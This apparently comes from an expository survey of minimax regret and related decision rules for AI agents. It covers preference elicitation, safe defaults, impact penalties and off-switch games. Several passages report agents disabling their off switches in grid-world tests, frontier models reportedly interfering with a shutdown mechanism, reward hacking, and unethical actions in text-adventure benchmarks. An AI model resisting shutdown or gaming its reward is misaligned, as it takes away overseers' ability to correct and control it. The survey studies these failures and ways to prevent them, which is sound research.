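Manski suggests that splitting also has a political advantage, because two groups that favour different policies may find it easier to bargain over shares than to agree on a single policy. If they used minimax regret, they would not have to agree on probabilities either.

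### If the agent may not mix

Without splitting or randomizing, minimax regret picks the action whose range has the higher midpoint, as the earlier comparison of the rules showed. For a contrast between −*l* and +*u*, this means taking the new action if the midpoint,

(*u* − *l*)/2,

is positive. For brief and full answers the midpoint is +1, so everyone gets full answers. A Bayesian who maximizes average welfare would make the same choice if the mean of her prior for the contrast were at the midpoint.

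Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, derive a midpoint rule for treatments that help some people but not others. The data reveal only a range for the share of people who benefit, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Their rule is to treat if

(lowest possible share + highest possible share)/2 > loss/(gain + loss),

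where the gain is what treatment adds for a person who benefits and the loss is what it costs for anyone else.

In the Perry Preschool data, the graduation rate was 67% with preschool and 49% without. The share of children who would graduate only because of preschool therefore lies between 18% and 51%, with a midpoint of 34.5%. If each of these children gains 1 unit from preschool and each remaining child loses 0.5 units, the threshold is 33.3%, which is below the midpoint, so the planner should provide preschool. If the loss is 0.6 units, the threshold rises to 37.5% and the planner should not. A small change in the assumed loss reverses the decision for every child, whereas the share assigned to preschool under a split would change only slightly.

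Zhang and colleagues apply the rule separately to groups of people with different observed characteristics. An agent that is not allowed to mix can therefore still treat groups differently, as long as it treats everyone within a group alike.

Ambiguity that widens the range equally in both directions does not move the midpoint. With 5% contrarians, for example, the contrast between full and brief answers widens to between −6 and +8, but its midpoint stays at +1, so everyone still gets full answers. The largest regret from giving everyone full answers rises from 4 to 6 units per user. Information that changes only one end of the range can reverse the choice. If the developers learned that at most half of the default-followers would be better off with full answers, the contrast would run from −4 to +1, and everyone would get brief answers.

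## When is it worth asking or experimenting before choosing?

So far the developers have had to choose knowing only that the share of users who prefer full answers is between 0.40 and 0.65. They could try to narrow that range first, for instance by asking a sample of users to pick a style with no default in place. How much this is worth depends on what the developers would do without the extra data.

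### The price of an answer

Suppose that a question costs *p* units per user and reveals the true welfare contrast. The developers can then give everyone the better style, so their regret is *p* whatever the answer turns out to be. If they do not ask, the lowest largest regret they can achieve is that of the 60–40 split. Under minimax regret, asking is therefore worthwhile if

*p* < *ul*/(*u* + *l*) = 24/10 = 2.4.

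No published study has priced a question about learned preferences this way, but the calculation needs only the range of the contrast.

If the developers must treat all users alike and may not randomize, their fallback is to give everyone full answers, which has a largest regret of 4. Asking the question is then worth up to 4 units per user. Asking is worth less when they can split users between the options, because splitting reduces the largest regret they face without asking.

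A Bayesian with a uniform prior on *s* would give everyone full answers without asking. Asking helps her only if it reveals that brief answers are better, which has a probability of 40%, and it then avoids an average loss of 2 units. Asking is therefore worth at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units per user to her. The option to split doesn't change this value, because she would not have split anyway.

| Rule | Highest price if the developers may split users | Highest price if they must treat users alike |
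|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 2.4 | 4 |
| Expected welfare, uniform prior | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Maximin | 0 | 2 |

A maximin agent that can split users would give up nothing to ask first, because an even split already guarantees 10 units. If users turn out to be evenly divided, 10 units is also the most it could get after asking.

Giving up 4 units for the answer is hard to defend, even if the agent may not mix styles and wants to avoid its worst case. On average, a Bayesian does at least as well by committing to her preferred style as by using the 60–40 split, which never loses more than 2.4 units. The answer is therefore worth at most 2.4 units to her under any prior over this range, and exactly 2.4 under the least favourable prior, which makes both styles equally good on average.

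These values are per user, so a survey with a fixed cost is easier to justify when there are more users. For 100,000 users, the survey would be worth up to 240,000 units under minimax regret. Enrolling more people in the original trial would be worth nothing once the developers know the two percentages.

The developers also need only the sign of the contrast, so learning whether at least 50% of users prefer full answers is worth the full 2.4 units. Learning whether at least 52.5% do, the midpoint of the range, is worth at most 1.6, because if the answer is no, the contrast still lies between −4 and +1, which leaves a largest regret of 0.8.

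Asking every user which style they prefer could be worth much more, because the assistant could then give each user that style. Average welfare would rise to 20 units, compared with the 10.5 that the Bayesian expects without asking, so to her, asking is worth up to 9.5 units per user. But every user would have to spend time answering, and people who ignore settings may answer carelessly.

### Learning from each cohort

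An agent that treats successive cohorts of people can also learn from the results. Manski proposes adaptive minimax regret, where the agent applies the static minimax-regret rule to each new cohort using what it has learned from earlier ones.

In his example, a school district knows that pupils complete 2.7 grades of high school on average in the four years after middle school. It could add a summer programme that prepares them for high school, but it knows nothing about the effect, so the average with the programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The share of pupils who should receive the programme is

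(upper bound − 2.7)/(upper bound − lower bound),

which is 1.3/4 = 0.325 for the first cohort. A year later, the district sees that 90% of these pupils have completed their first year. The average is then at least 0.9, and at most 3.9 if everyone completes the remaining three years. The share for the next cohort is (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9) = 0.4.

| Year | Latest completion rate in the programme | Possible average with the programme | Share given the programme | Largest regret, in grades per pupil |
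|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 70% | 3.1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, calculated from Manski's figures, also shows the most the district should pay per pupil for an immediate answer. This maximum falls each year as the range narrows.

A maximin district would never try the programme, because its worst possible result is zero grades. A Bayesian district would not try it either if it thought every average from 0 to 4 equally likely and considered only the present cohort, since it would expect an average of 2. Neither district would discover that the programme adds 0.4 grades. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski counts this lost learning as a disadvantage of institutions that favour existing policies. A Bayesian district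 that also considered later cohorts might try the programme on a few pupils.

Manski's rule gives each cohort the allocation that minimizes its own largest regret, so no cohort makes such a sacrifice, and the knowledge gained is a by-product. The rule therefore does not set the share for its value as an experiment. In a large district, a random sample of a few hundred pupils would reveal the completion rates almost as well as a third of the cohort would, so only hedging can justify the larger share.

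Ordinary trials usually treat a much smaller part of the population. Manski notes that US drug approval trials typically give the new drug to two or three thousand people, while hundreds of thousands or millions may have the disease. Trials also tend to recruit volunteers, whereas his rule draws at random from everyone the policy would affect.

A planner can sometimes learn without splitting people between treatments. Manski adds a second wave of infections to the x-pox example, so that giving each treatment to half of the early patients saves half of them and everyone who falls ill later. Because exactly one treatment works, giving all the early patients the same one would reveal just as much. The school district could likewise learn by enrolling every pupil, and would learn nothing new only if it kept everyone on the curriculum whose results it already knows.

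### When the outcome does not show what people wanted

The school district can learn because it can count completed grades. Developers who give full answers to 60% of users get no comparable record of who wanted them. Users who follow the default accept whichever style they receive, so each new cohort would produce the same bounds of 40% and 65%. Adaptive minimax regret would therefore keep assigning full answers to 60% of users.

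In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out that an agent can observe how its environment responds to its actions but can rarely observe a person's rewards. They call the usual assumption that rewards are observable a "convenient fiction".

Developers could record something else, such as how long people spend reading. Manski warns about such substitutes in medicine, where a trial may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. With preferences, it may not even be clear whether a higher value is good or bad. A user who spends longer on a full answer may be interested, or she may be searching for the one sentence she needs. Developers would need a behavioural model to tell these cases apart.

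The developers could instead collect evidence that depends on what the default-followers want. Suppose they change each user's default once to find out who follows it, then ask those people which style they prefer. Half of them reply, and 60% of the replies favour full answers. If the replies are truthful and those who didn't reply could prefer either style, between 30% and 80% of default-followers prefer full answers. The contrast then lies between −1 and +4. The share of users who receive full answers rises from 60% to 80%, and the largest regret falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Adaptive minimax regret works again, but only because the developers assume the replies are truthful.

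### Choosing which question to ask

An agent with many options usually cannot ask about all of them. An early paper by Wang and Boutilier, *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, compared ways of reducing minimax regret with as few questions as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) argues that people often lack the ability or patience to describe their preferences completely, and that a good decision rarely requires them to. An agent does not need to know exactly how someone ranks options that are unavailable or certain to be worse than another option.

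Their method uses a utility function *u*, which gives each option a number for how good it is. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Keep the set *U* of all utility functions that fit the answers so far.
2. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret over *U*, and the rival that could beat it by the most.
3. If that regret is low enough, or further questions would cost too much, choose the option and stop.
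4. Otherwise ask a question, remove the utility functions that the answer rules out, and return to step 2.

Suppose an agent is choosing a flat for someone. Flat A is worth between 55 and 70 to her, B between 40 and 80, and C between 0 and 50. The agent would choose A, which could be worth up to 25 less than B. Boutilier and colleagues compare several ways to choose the next question. One, called "halve largest gap", asks about the widest range, which here is C's, but her answer can't change the choice because C is worth less than A anywhere in its range.

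In another strategy, called "current solution", the agent asks only about its present choice and the strongest alternative. Of the two, B has the wider range, so the agent asks whether B is worth at least 60. If she says no, the agent keeps A, with a regret of at most 5. If she says yes, it switches to B, with a regret of at most 10. One question reduces the largest possible regret from 25 to at most 10, even though the agent learns nothing more about C.

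Few people could say whether a flat is worth 60 on such a scale, so the agent can ask the user whether she would prefer the flat to a lottery with a 60% chance of the best possible outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, make the questions easier by varying a few features at a time and holding the related ones fixed. They tested the method on simulated customers choosing a rental car from about 61 billion possible configurations. Most of their strategies reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Only strategies that also asked about complete outcomes could reduce it to zero.

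Regan and Boutilier extended the method to sequences of actions, where the reward function is unknown and the agent chooses a policy. Their version of the "current solution" strategy gives more weight to rewards that the present policy or its rival would collect often. In randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy that was certainly optimal. By then, the ranges of possible rewards still had about 68% of their original total width. The strategy of halving the largest gap reduced that width to about 16% but reduced regret more slowly.

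They also compared these regret-based questions with ones based on a maximin policy. Except at the very start, the regret-based questions led to policies with better worst-case welfare, which is surprising because maximin is designed to maximize exactly that. In a larger problem about sharing computer resources, regret-based questions covered 12% of the possible combinations of situation and action, compared with 68% for maximin.

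All these simulated users answered without error. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that a real person may confuse the reward of a situation with the value of what it leads to. If someone says that boarding a train is worth a lot because of where the train is going, the agent may count the benefit of the destination twice.

### Eliciting values for heart transplants

Sometimes the agent needs to know more than which option to choose today. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied what people think a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Participants compared the overall results of two hypothetical systems, rather than choosing which of two patients should receive a heart. The results covered six measures, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting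 list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Participants could say that a pair was too close to call.

The researchers assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six measures, so they need to find the weights. Their algorithm first asks up to 30 questions, each chosen to cut through the middle of the set of weights that still fit the answers so far. It then makes a fine grid of candidates, has the participant rank a small sample, and discards every candidate that the ranking rules out.

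With *d* measures and a permitted error of *ε* in the weights, the expected number of questions in this second stage grows at most in proportion to

*d*² log²(1/*ε*) log(*d* log(1/*ε*)).

Any method that always achieves this accuracy needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to *d* log(1/*ε*). Without the weighted-sum assumption, this number can grow exponentially with *d*, even if people always prefer more of each measure. The guarantee also assumes that participants answer without error.

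The 26 participants came from academic communities and answered an average of about 40 questions each (range 17 to 74). Zilberstein and colleagues then tested the weights on ten new comparisons per person. The weights correctly predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding pairs that participants found too close to call. The permitted error in the weights was only 0.05, so most of the wrong predictions probably came from inconsistent answers or preferences that a weighted sum does not capture.

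A method based on minimax regret could have stopped once it found a good policy. Zilberstein and colleagues recovered the full weights instead because they wanted to average them across participants and reuse them when the patients, the supply of hearts or the possible policies change. Low regret for one set of policies doesn't guarantee low regret for another. In the example of the flats, if someone else rented A and B, the agent would have to start asking about C.

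They also show how the two goals are related. If *û* is the estimated set of weights and *u* the true one, both scaled to length one, the regret over all hypothetical results of length one is

1 − *û*·*u* = ½‖*û* − *u*‖².

To keep regret low for every conceivable set of results, an agent therefore has to learn the weights accurately. In simulations, the new algorithm needed fewer questions than the regret-based one to reach a given accuracy. This does not show which algorithm would find a single good policy sooner.

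Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximize the result. In a simulation using records from 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility of an ideal policy based on knowledge of the future, compared with 66% for current American policy. But always choosing the patient expected to gain the most life years achieved 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from life years, the measure with the greatest weight, and asking about the other five added little. Averaging also assumes that everyone's weights are on the same scale, and the participants' answers cannot justify comparing people in this way.

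### Asking for choices or for instructions

People can also describe what they want in words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether these descriptions give an AI system more information than people's choices do. In the experiment, 267 people in the United States made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Their payment could depend on the agent's decisions, so they had a reason to write carefully. They then made 13 similar choices themselves.

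The language model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of a person's later choices when given their past choices, 71% when given the written instructions, and 65% when given no information about the person. Two past choices from the harder problems were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions. Two choices from easy problems raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

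The difference seems to arise mainly because good instructions are hard to write. When Claude wrote the instructions itself from a person's 13 choices, they predicted 73% of that person's later choices. The advantage of choices over instructions was larger for people who often violated expected utility theory, for example by reversing their preference when all the chances of winning shrank in proportion. Such people are also a problem for the previous methods, which interpret every answer to a lottery question as if the person followed that theory.

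Ellis and Huang measure how well each method predicts behaviour, but predicting behaviour is not always the right goal for an agent. Someone might write "don't let me play safe just because I'm nervous" and then play safe in all 13 later choices. An agent that followed their written instruction might serve them better, but the experiment would count its decisions as errors.

People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The agent using past choices was more accurate for 46% of participants and the one using instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When participants were asked which agent should decide for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. An agent could instead ask for a few more choices and check which method predicts them better.

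## When is it better to stay close to a safe default?

An agent sometimes has to act before anyone can answer its questions. It can then fall back on a default, the action that continues if the agent changes nothing. People often know from experience how well the default works, while a new action could turn out much better or much worse.

Suppose an assistant could run a script that tidies a user's files. Compared with leaving the files alone, the user gains 6 units if the script works and loses 600 if it deletes something irreplaceable. The assistant has no credible odds for either result.

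### Lopsided bounds

Write *w* for the welfare from the default, and suppose that the welfare from the new action lies between *L* and *U*, with *w* somewhere in between. Maximin keeps the default whenever *L* is below *w*, however large *U* is, and as we saw earlier, noisy data in favour of the new action do not change its choice. Under minimax regret, the earlier formula for separate bounds gives the new action the share

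*δ* = (*U* − *w*)/(*U* − *L*).

For the script, *w* is 0, *L* is −600 and *U* is 6, so the share is 6/606, or about 1%, and the largest regret is 5.94 units. With a single user, the assistant would run the script with about 1% probability. The table shows how the share depends on what the agent could gain or lose.

| Possible gain | Possible loss | Share under maximin | Share under minimax regret | Largest regret under minimax regret |
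|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0% | 50% | 3 |
| 600 | 600 | 0% | 50% | 300 |
| 6 | 600 | 0% | 1% | 5.94 |
| 600 | 6 | 0% | 99% | 5.94 |

The range in the second row is a hundred times wider than in the first, but minimax regret still splits evenly. It favours the default only when the possible loss exceeds the possible gain, so ambiguity alone is no reason for caution. Manski makes a related point about institutions, such as American drug regulators, that keep an existing treatment unless there is considerable evidence for a new one. They treat wrongly adopting the new treatment as worse than wrongly rejecting it, and he sees no intrinsic reason for this asymmetry.

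A 1% chance of losing the files is hard to defend because taking it reduces the largest regret by only 0.06 units, from the 6 units of always keeping the default. Over 100 independent choices like this one, the assistant would also have a 63% chance of destroying something at least once if every script were harmful.

The share shrinks as the possible loss grows, from 0.1% for a loss of 6,000 units toward zero as the loss increases without limit. But the share multiplied by the loss approaches 6, so the expected loss in the worst state does not shrink. An agent that minimizes average squared regret takes less risk, and would run the original script with a probability of about 0.01%. Minimax regret with randomization gives the action a positive probability for any finite loss, so if developers think that no chance of some loss is acceptable, they have to rule out an action that could cause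 it beforehand.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

The assistant in this example knows what could go wrong, but in practice designers may never have thought about the situation that causes the harm. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by treating a designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants instead of as a complete definition of it.

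"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so her reward function gives no information about how bad lava is.

Let *r̃* be the reward function she wrote and *r*\* the one she has in mind. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour on the test maps:

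P(*r̃* | *r*\*) ∝ exp(*β* *J*(*π*<sub>*r̃*</sub>; *r*\*)).

Here *π*<sub>*r̃*</sub> is the policy that the robot follows on those maps when it maximizes *r̃*, *J* is the true reward that this policy earns, and *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for *r*\*. The robot then samples some reward functions from this distribution and chooses the route whose lowest reward under these functions is highest. Maximizing their average would not make it cautious, because an average of reward functions is just another reward function.

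In tests on simulated maps with 5% lava, a robot that maximized the written reward drove through the lava, while the cautious robot went around it. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and received 50 numerical measurements of each patch of ground. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer's reward was based directly on these measurements. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into the three familiar types. The robot then had to infer rewards from routes planned on the sorted ground, which has a more complicated relationship to the raw measurements.

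Planning for the worst case also requires the common zero point mentioned earlier, and the choice of zero point sets the default. If staying put has the same value under every candidate, the robot stays put unless some route is better under all of them. If typical behaviour on the test maps is what has the same value under every candidate, the robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The second choice worked better in a preliminary comparison, probably because the new maps were similar to the old ones.

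### Preserving what the agent could do later

Inverse reward design works well only if the robot considers reward functions close to the true one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a method that does not need this, called attainable utility preservation. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve, and people's real goal may be one of them. The method therefore penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which can be chosen at random.

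Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected total reward the agent could earn for goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is the written reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an agent has three other goals, for which it could earn 10, 6 and 4 points if it did nothing. A shortcut that breaks a vase reduces the 10 to 2, a change of 8 out of 20, or 0.4. If the penalty weight *λ* is 0.67, a shortcut with a written reward of 1 is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.73, which is less than a longer route that earns 0.9 and changes nothing. If *λ* is 0.2, the shortcut is worth 0.92, so the agent takes it and breaks the vase.

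The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that someone has switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling its off switch.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The penalized agents did better, but their results depended on what each agent compared its actions with.

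| How the agent measured its impact | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Compared with the starting state | It disabled its off switch and blocked a pallet that was already moving |
| Compared with a world where it had never acted | It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to be broken |
| Compared with doing nothing now, counting only losses of ability | It disabled its off switch |
| Compared with doing nothing now, without modelling later inaction | It disabled its off switch |
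| Compared with doing nothing now and for several steps afterwards, counting gains and losses | Nothing in these five tests |

The fourth version failed because it underestimated delayed effects. Suppose one of the goals earns a point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points in total. Doing nothing for one step is still worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1 point. The successful version assumed that the agent would keep doing nothing, in which case someone would switch it off.

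In one of the grid worlds, five randomly chosen goals were enough to prevent the side effect. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method preserves the agent's options, which may differ from those of the people the agent affects. A robot could lock someone out of a room without losing any of its own options. The paper instead requires the agent to meet a standard of acceptable treatment for the affected person before it pursues its own goal.

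A test from 2026 applies a similar penalty to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the *Q* values with scores from several overseers. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposed action and for a default action. Its strength *λ* changes after every step:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(harm − target),

where *η* is a small fixed number. The agent becomes more cautious after harm above the target and less cautious otherwise.

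They tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that can reward players for behaving unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of a smaller model acted as overseers. The table gives results for one game.

| Rule | Rate of ethical violations | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty, target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
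| Penalty, target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Always taking the default gave up about a third of the reward, while a moderate penalty reduced violations by about 40% with no apparent loss of reward. But the default was harmless by definition, because it was the option with the fewest violations at each step and the researchers counted only violations beyond that minimum. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and losing the irreplaceable files would be one for a user.

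### Letting a person switch the agent off

In 1951, Alan Turing discussed keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But an agent usually cannot achieve its goal once it is off, so it may have a reason to prevent shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can instead have a reason to allow it, if the agent is uncertain what a person wants and tries to serve her.

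The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Let *c* be the value of the action to her, compared with zero for switching off. If she allows the action exactly when *c* is positive, waiting has expected value E[max(*c*, 0)]. If the agent decides without her, it can expect at most max(E[*c*], 0), which is never greater.

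Suppose the assistant estimates that its script has a 99.5% chance of gaining 6 units and a 0.5% chance of losing 600. Running it at once is worth 5.97 − 3 = 2.97 units on average. If the user can recognize a harmful script, waiting for her decision is worth 5.97. The assistant should therefore wait, even though it is almost sure that the script is good. If the user is perfectly reliable and asking her loses no value, waiting has zero regret whatever the probabilities are.

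Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. In the script example, suppose the user always stops harmful scripts but also stops some good ones. Waiting is still better as long as she stops fewer than about half of the good ones.

Designers could make an agent defer more by making it less certain of what people want than the evidence warrants. But an agent that is too uncertain cannot tell which action to propose, so this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

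The person may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

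| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should allow the code only if she has the new version. The average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old-version code at once and waits only with new-version code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If it could tell her which code it has, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that more limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make the best policy defer less often.

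*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as part of what a person communicates to an agent, along with her preferences about other outcomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would treat a request to shut down as a credible signal, so it would not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, even if everything that followed was the same.

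These arguments apply to agents that try to serve people's preferences, and a trained model may not behave like one. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found in 2026 that some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

### When the default is harmful

All these designs work best if the default is reasonably good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give three reasons to expect that a world without the agent suits people fairly well. People have already improved their surroundings, they will keep doing so, and evolution has fitted some of their needs, such as the need for oxygen, to the world. In a simple grid example, the world without the agent is worth about 7.8 units, compared with zero for a course of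 events unrelated to anyone's preferences. About 4.1 units come from the present state and 3.7 from the improvements people will make.

A default can be much worse than the alternative, even without the arguably contrived assumption that people start from a bad state and tend to make it worse. In the Perry Preschool experiment, for example, children without the programme were much less likely to finish high school.

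Stopping an agent is different from never having deployed it. An electricity company that has not yet handed its grid to an agent can continue as before, but once its engineers depend on the agent, switching it off during a storm could cause a blackout.

When the default is also risky, the agent should compare its risk with that of the alternative. Suppose the user's disk may be about to fail and the script also makes a backup. Running the script could then save 600 units or lose 600, so under minimax regret the agent runs it with a probability of 50% instead of 1%.

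Staying close to a default can be better than either following it exactly or ignoring it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward function based only on outcomes. Under their assumptions, the designer would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to prevent catastrophe. With less information, the agent would do worse than a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the reward. One assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, but they argue that allowing some generalization would probably not solve the problem.

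They then consider an agent that chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies to maximize

*λ* × (expected written reward) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*<sub>0</sub>),

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is a mixture of the best uninformed policies and *D* measures how far *P* departs from it. Even if the reward function can carry only a little information about what people want, there is a reward function and a value of *λ* for which this agent does better than *P*<sub>0</sub> on average. The theorem does not tell designers how to find them.

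### Which worst case?

A cautious agent's choices depend heavily on which possibilities it considers. If developers decide that the script could lose at most 60 units, an agent using minimax regret runs it with 9% probability. If they set the maximum loss at 6,000, the probability falls to 0.1%. When no data limit the loss, the choice depends on the worst outcome the developers can imagine.

An agent that considers too many reward functions may never act. Suppose that for every reward function it considers, it also considers the opposite, as Armstrong and Mindermann's results would allow, and that the default is worth zero under all of them. An action worth 10 under one reward function is then worth −10 under the opposite one, so maximin never ranks any action above the default.

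In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues argue that the worst case is also a poor standard for judging harm from misaligned agents. It describes what a capable and malicious agent would do, while the usual concern is an agent that causes harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In their example, the worst case for someone with a phobia of spiders who is building a city in Minecraft is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. Random changes might destroy the city, but they would almost never produce that outcome.

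Calculating the worst case separately for each option can also make an agent too pessimistic. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves in a simplified model that pessimism can help when choosing among a language model's answers, but *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which it fails. One of two new answers is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data don't show which. Each answer's worst case is 0, so a pessimistic agent has no basis for choosing between them. If it could also decline to answer, and declining was worth 0.1, it would do that. But tossing a coin between the answers would be worth 0.5 on average, because they cannot both be worth 0.

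### Caution and learning

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will never find out which unfamiliar things are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that their lava-avoiding robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important part of the solution, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) built on their model.

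Feedback can correct a reward function that is too pessimistic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method for repairing written reward functions with preference feedback. In a traffic simulation, the written reward left out the benefit of faster traffic, and one round of feedback repaired it. In a pandemic simulation, repairing a faulty reward took less data than learning a new one from scratch.

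When nobody can say in advance whether an action is good, a small trial may be worth the risk. Suppose the assistant serves 100,000 users and tries its script on 100 of them. Even if all 100 lose 600 units each, the average loss across all users is 0.6 units, while a script that works could eventually gain almost 6 units per user. The loss stays this small only if the harm shows up before the assistant runs the script for everyone else and doesn't spread beyond the users in the trial. If one mistake could damage files that all users share, even a trial with one user would put everyone at risk.

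## How is a policy chosen when a whole reward function is unknown?

Most of the choices so far were between two or three actions, but an agent that acts over many steps chooses a policy. Even a small problem with 10 situations and 5 actions in each has nearly ten million policies that never randomize, and its reward function contains 50 unknown numbers. The same decision rules apply, but using them to choose a policy requires a difficult calculation.

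### Counting what a policy does

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the odds of the next situation depend only on the present situation and the action. Researchers describe each policy in it by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there:

*x*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> P(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *s*, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*).

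Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of *r*(*s*, *a*)*x*(*s*, *a*) over all situations and actions, or *r*·*x* for short.

Visits must also balance. If *p*<sub>0</sub> gives the odds of starting in each situation, then for every situation *s*′

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *x*(*s*′, *a*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*s*′) + *γ* Σ<sub>*s*,*a*</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*).

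The left side counts visits to *s*′, and the right side counts starts and arrivals there. Any non-negative *x* that satisfies these equations comes from some policy. Under that policy, the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of *x* over all actions in *s*.

Let 𝓡 be the identified set of reward functions and *y* the occupancy measure of a rival policy. Minimax regret then solves

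min<sub>*x*</sub> max<sub>*r* ∈ 𝓡</sub> max<sub>*y*</sub> *r*·(*y* − *x*).

The agent picks *x*, and an imaginary adversary picks the reward function and the rival policy that together make *x* look worst.

### A robot that can work fast or carefully

Suppose a delivery robot can work fast, carefully or steadily at each step. Its user gives speed a weight of *w* and care a weight of 1 − *w*. A fast step earns *w*, a careful step earns 1 − *w*, and a steady step achieves 0.6 of each, so it earns 0.6 whatever *w* is. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the same kind of step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the reward for one step. Always working fast is therefore worth 10*w*, always working carefully 10(1 − *w*), and always working steadily 6. The robot knows only that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

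| Policy | Value if *w* = 0.3 | Value if *w* = 0.8 | Lowest value | Largest regret | Average value, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Always careful | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Always steady | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
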